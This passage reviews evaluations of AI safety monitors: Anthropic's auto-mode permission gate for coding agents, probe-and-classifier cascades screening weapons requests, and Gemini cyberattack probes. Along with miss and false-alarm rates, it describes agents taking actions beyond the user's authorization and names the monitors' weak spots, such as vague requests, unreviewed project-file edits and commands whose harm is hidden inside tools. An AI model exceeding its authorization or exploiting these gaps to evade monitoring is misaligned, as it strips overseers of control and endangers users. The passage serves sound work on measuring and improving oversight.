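The first independent test gave much worse results than Anthropic's. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for server and software maintenance that were deliberately vague about which things the agent could change or how much risk was acceptable. They judged 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorization (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

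Part of the problem was that the monitor doesn't review edits to project files, which made up 37% of the 253 actions. But among the 160 actions it did review, it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorized ones and 31.9% of the authorized ones, so its verdicts on these requests were no better than chance.

Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because the requests were so different. Anthropic had already found that the monitor's main weakness was judging what the user had agreed to, and Ji and colleagues tested only cases where that was hard. A developer whose users write vague requests should expect a miss rate well above 17%.

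Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, tested a monitor on actions that the agent never chose to take. They used 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office jobs. For each task, they generated actions that it didn't require, such as changing the wrong standing payment when the user had asked to update the rent, and made the agent propose them. This makes hidden misses less of a problem, because the testers know which actions each task needs.

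With Sonnet 5 as the monitor, auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded actions, weighted by potential harm. The four other systems allowed 8% to 11% with the same model. But auto mode refused only 1.3% to 2.5% of the actions that a task legitimately allowed, while the others refused 5% to 32%. Much of the difference could therefore come from auto mode being more lenient.

Some unneeded actions are harmless, such as checking an account balance, and Anthropic doesn't design auto mode to block those. Without the weighting, auto mode allowed 54% of the unneeded actions, so it blocked a larger share of the more harmful ones. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the test with identical input, auto mode gave different verdicts on 4% to 5% of the actions.

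The newest test, from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), separates monitor errors caused by poor judgement from those caused by missing evidence. It has 102 tasks in which a requested command ran a project tool that also deleted or overwrote important files. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a monitor that read only the request and the command could not tell them apart.

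Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the safe twins. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode and 71.6% without a monitor. On a second set of 682 tasks with more varied dangers, the rates were 14.8% and 19.7% respectively. The monitor was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, so these figures don't describe auto mode as Anthropic supplies it. The runs without a monitor also used different software around the agent, which may account for some of the difference in harm.

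Wu and colleagues then replaced auto mode's check with their own, which first runs each command in a sandbox and gives the monitor a short report of what changed. With the same agent and the same monitor model inside Claude Code, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the paired tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the varied ones. Their check blocked the command in only 2.0% of the safe twins. In the version that ran outside Claude Code, the report raised the cost per task from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. For this kind of defect, the same cheap monitor did far better with the report than with the command alone.

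### A first stage that costs almost nothing

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers look for exchanges in which someone seeks help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version, a cascade whose first stage needs very little compute. That stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that the generator computes internally as it reads and writes. The generator produces those numbers anyway, so the only extra computation is the sum. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model.

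The probe screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score combines both verdicts, weighting the probe's slightly more. Anthropic ran it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording the system's verdicts without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in every 110 escalated exchanges.

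| System | Compute, relative to the older system | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides of the exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Most of the last reduction in compute came from changing the first stage. In the third system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalated about 10% of the traffic to it. If running the larger classifier on everything takes 1 unit of compute, this cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Replacing that stage with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of the traffic brings the total down to about 0.055, an eighth as much. Anthropic's *Next-generation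 Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra compute for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes a drop of 87%, from 0.38% of queries in the original system to 0.05%. But the older system in the table refused only 0.073%, and compared with that system the drop is about a third. The two intermediate systems also refused fewer queries than the final one. The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so it only approximates the false-alarm rate.

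Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than another separate classifier's scores did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining the two separate classifiers. This supports the earlier argument that a second check is most useful when it has different evidence. The probe, which provided that check here, was also the cheapest monitor.

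### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has deployed similar probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared them with full language models that read the same requests. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The table compares the probe the researchers chose for further tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using test requests of known types.

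| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on short, legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses on short harmful requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Range of miss rates across five sets of harmful requests | 2% to 42% | 6% to 21% |
| Weighted error | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The overall weighted error is only 2.6%, despite a miss rate of 42% on one set, because it counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as misses. That weighting is a reasonable way to choose a threshold when nearly all requests are harmless, but it can hide a high miss rate.

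Even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% is too high for a probe that blocks requests on its own. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, only about 1.3% of the probe's flags would be correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested cascades that send a language model only the cases the probe is unsure about. Sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. One cascade had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

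The tests covered only users' inputs, not the model's outputs. The error rates also come from collected and artificial requests, so they don't show how many flags the probes raise in daily use. Anthropic's trial used a month of real traffic but gives no miss rate for it.

### What a company's own figures leave out

Operating records are good evidence about volume, running costs and false alarms, but they provide little evidence about misses unless someone audits the outputs that passed. The miss rates above all come from incidents that people noticed, artificial cases and deliberately difficult tests, rather than from random audits of passed outputs.

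Without that information, even a high number of interventions is hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, include a denial by auto mode, and takes this as evidence that the monitor is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session in which the monitor reviews 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one denial, so false alarms alone could explain Gusto's figure.

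The records also describe particular versions of the monitor and the agent. Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate in March 2026 with Sonnet 4.6 as the monitor, and has since changed the monitor's rules and the information it receives. The agents have changed too. A better agent may attempt fewer dangerous actions, but those may be harder to recognize, just as stronger generators' wrong answers were in the mathematics experiments. The August comparison can't show such a change, because the vendor supplied the dangerous commands, which would have been the same whichever agent was running.

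Companies also decide which tests to commission and which results to publish, and a good result helps sell the product. Anthropic did publish its 17% miss rate and the Apollo misses, which makes the record more credible. Outside researchers don't have this conflict of interest, but they can't sample real sessions, so they have had to build their own tasks and, in one case, substitute another company's model. An independent auditor with access to a random sample of the actions that auto mode allowed could estimate the missing figure directly.
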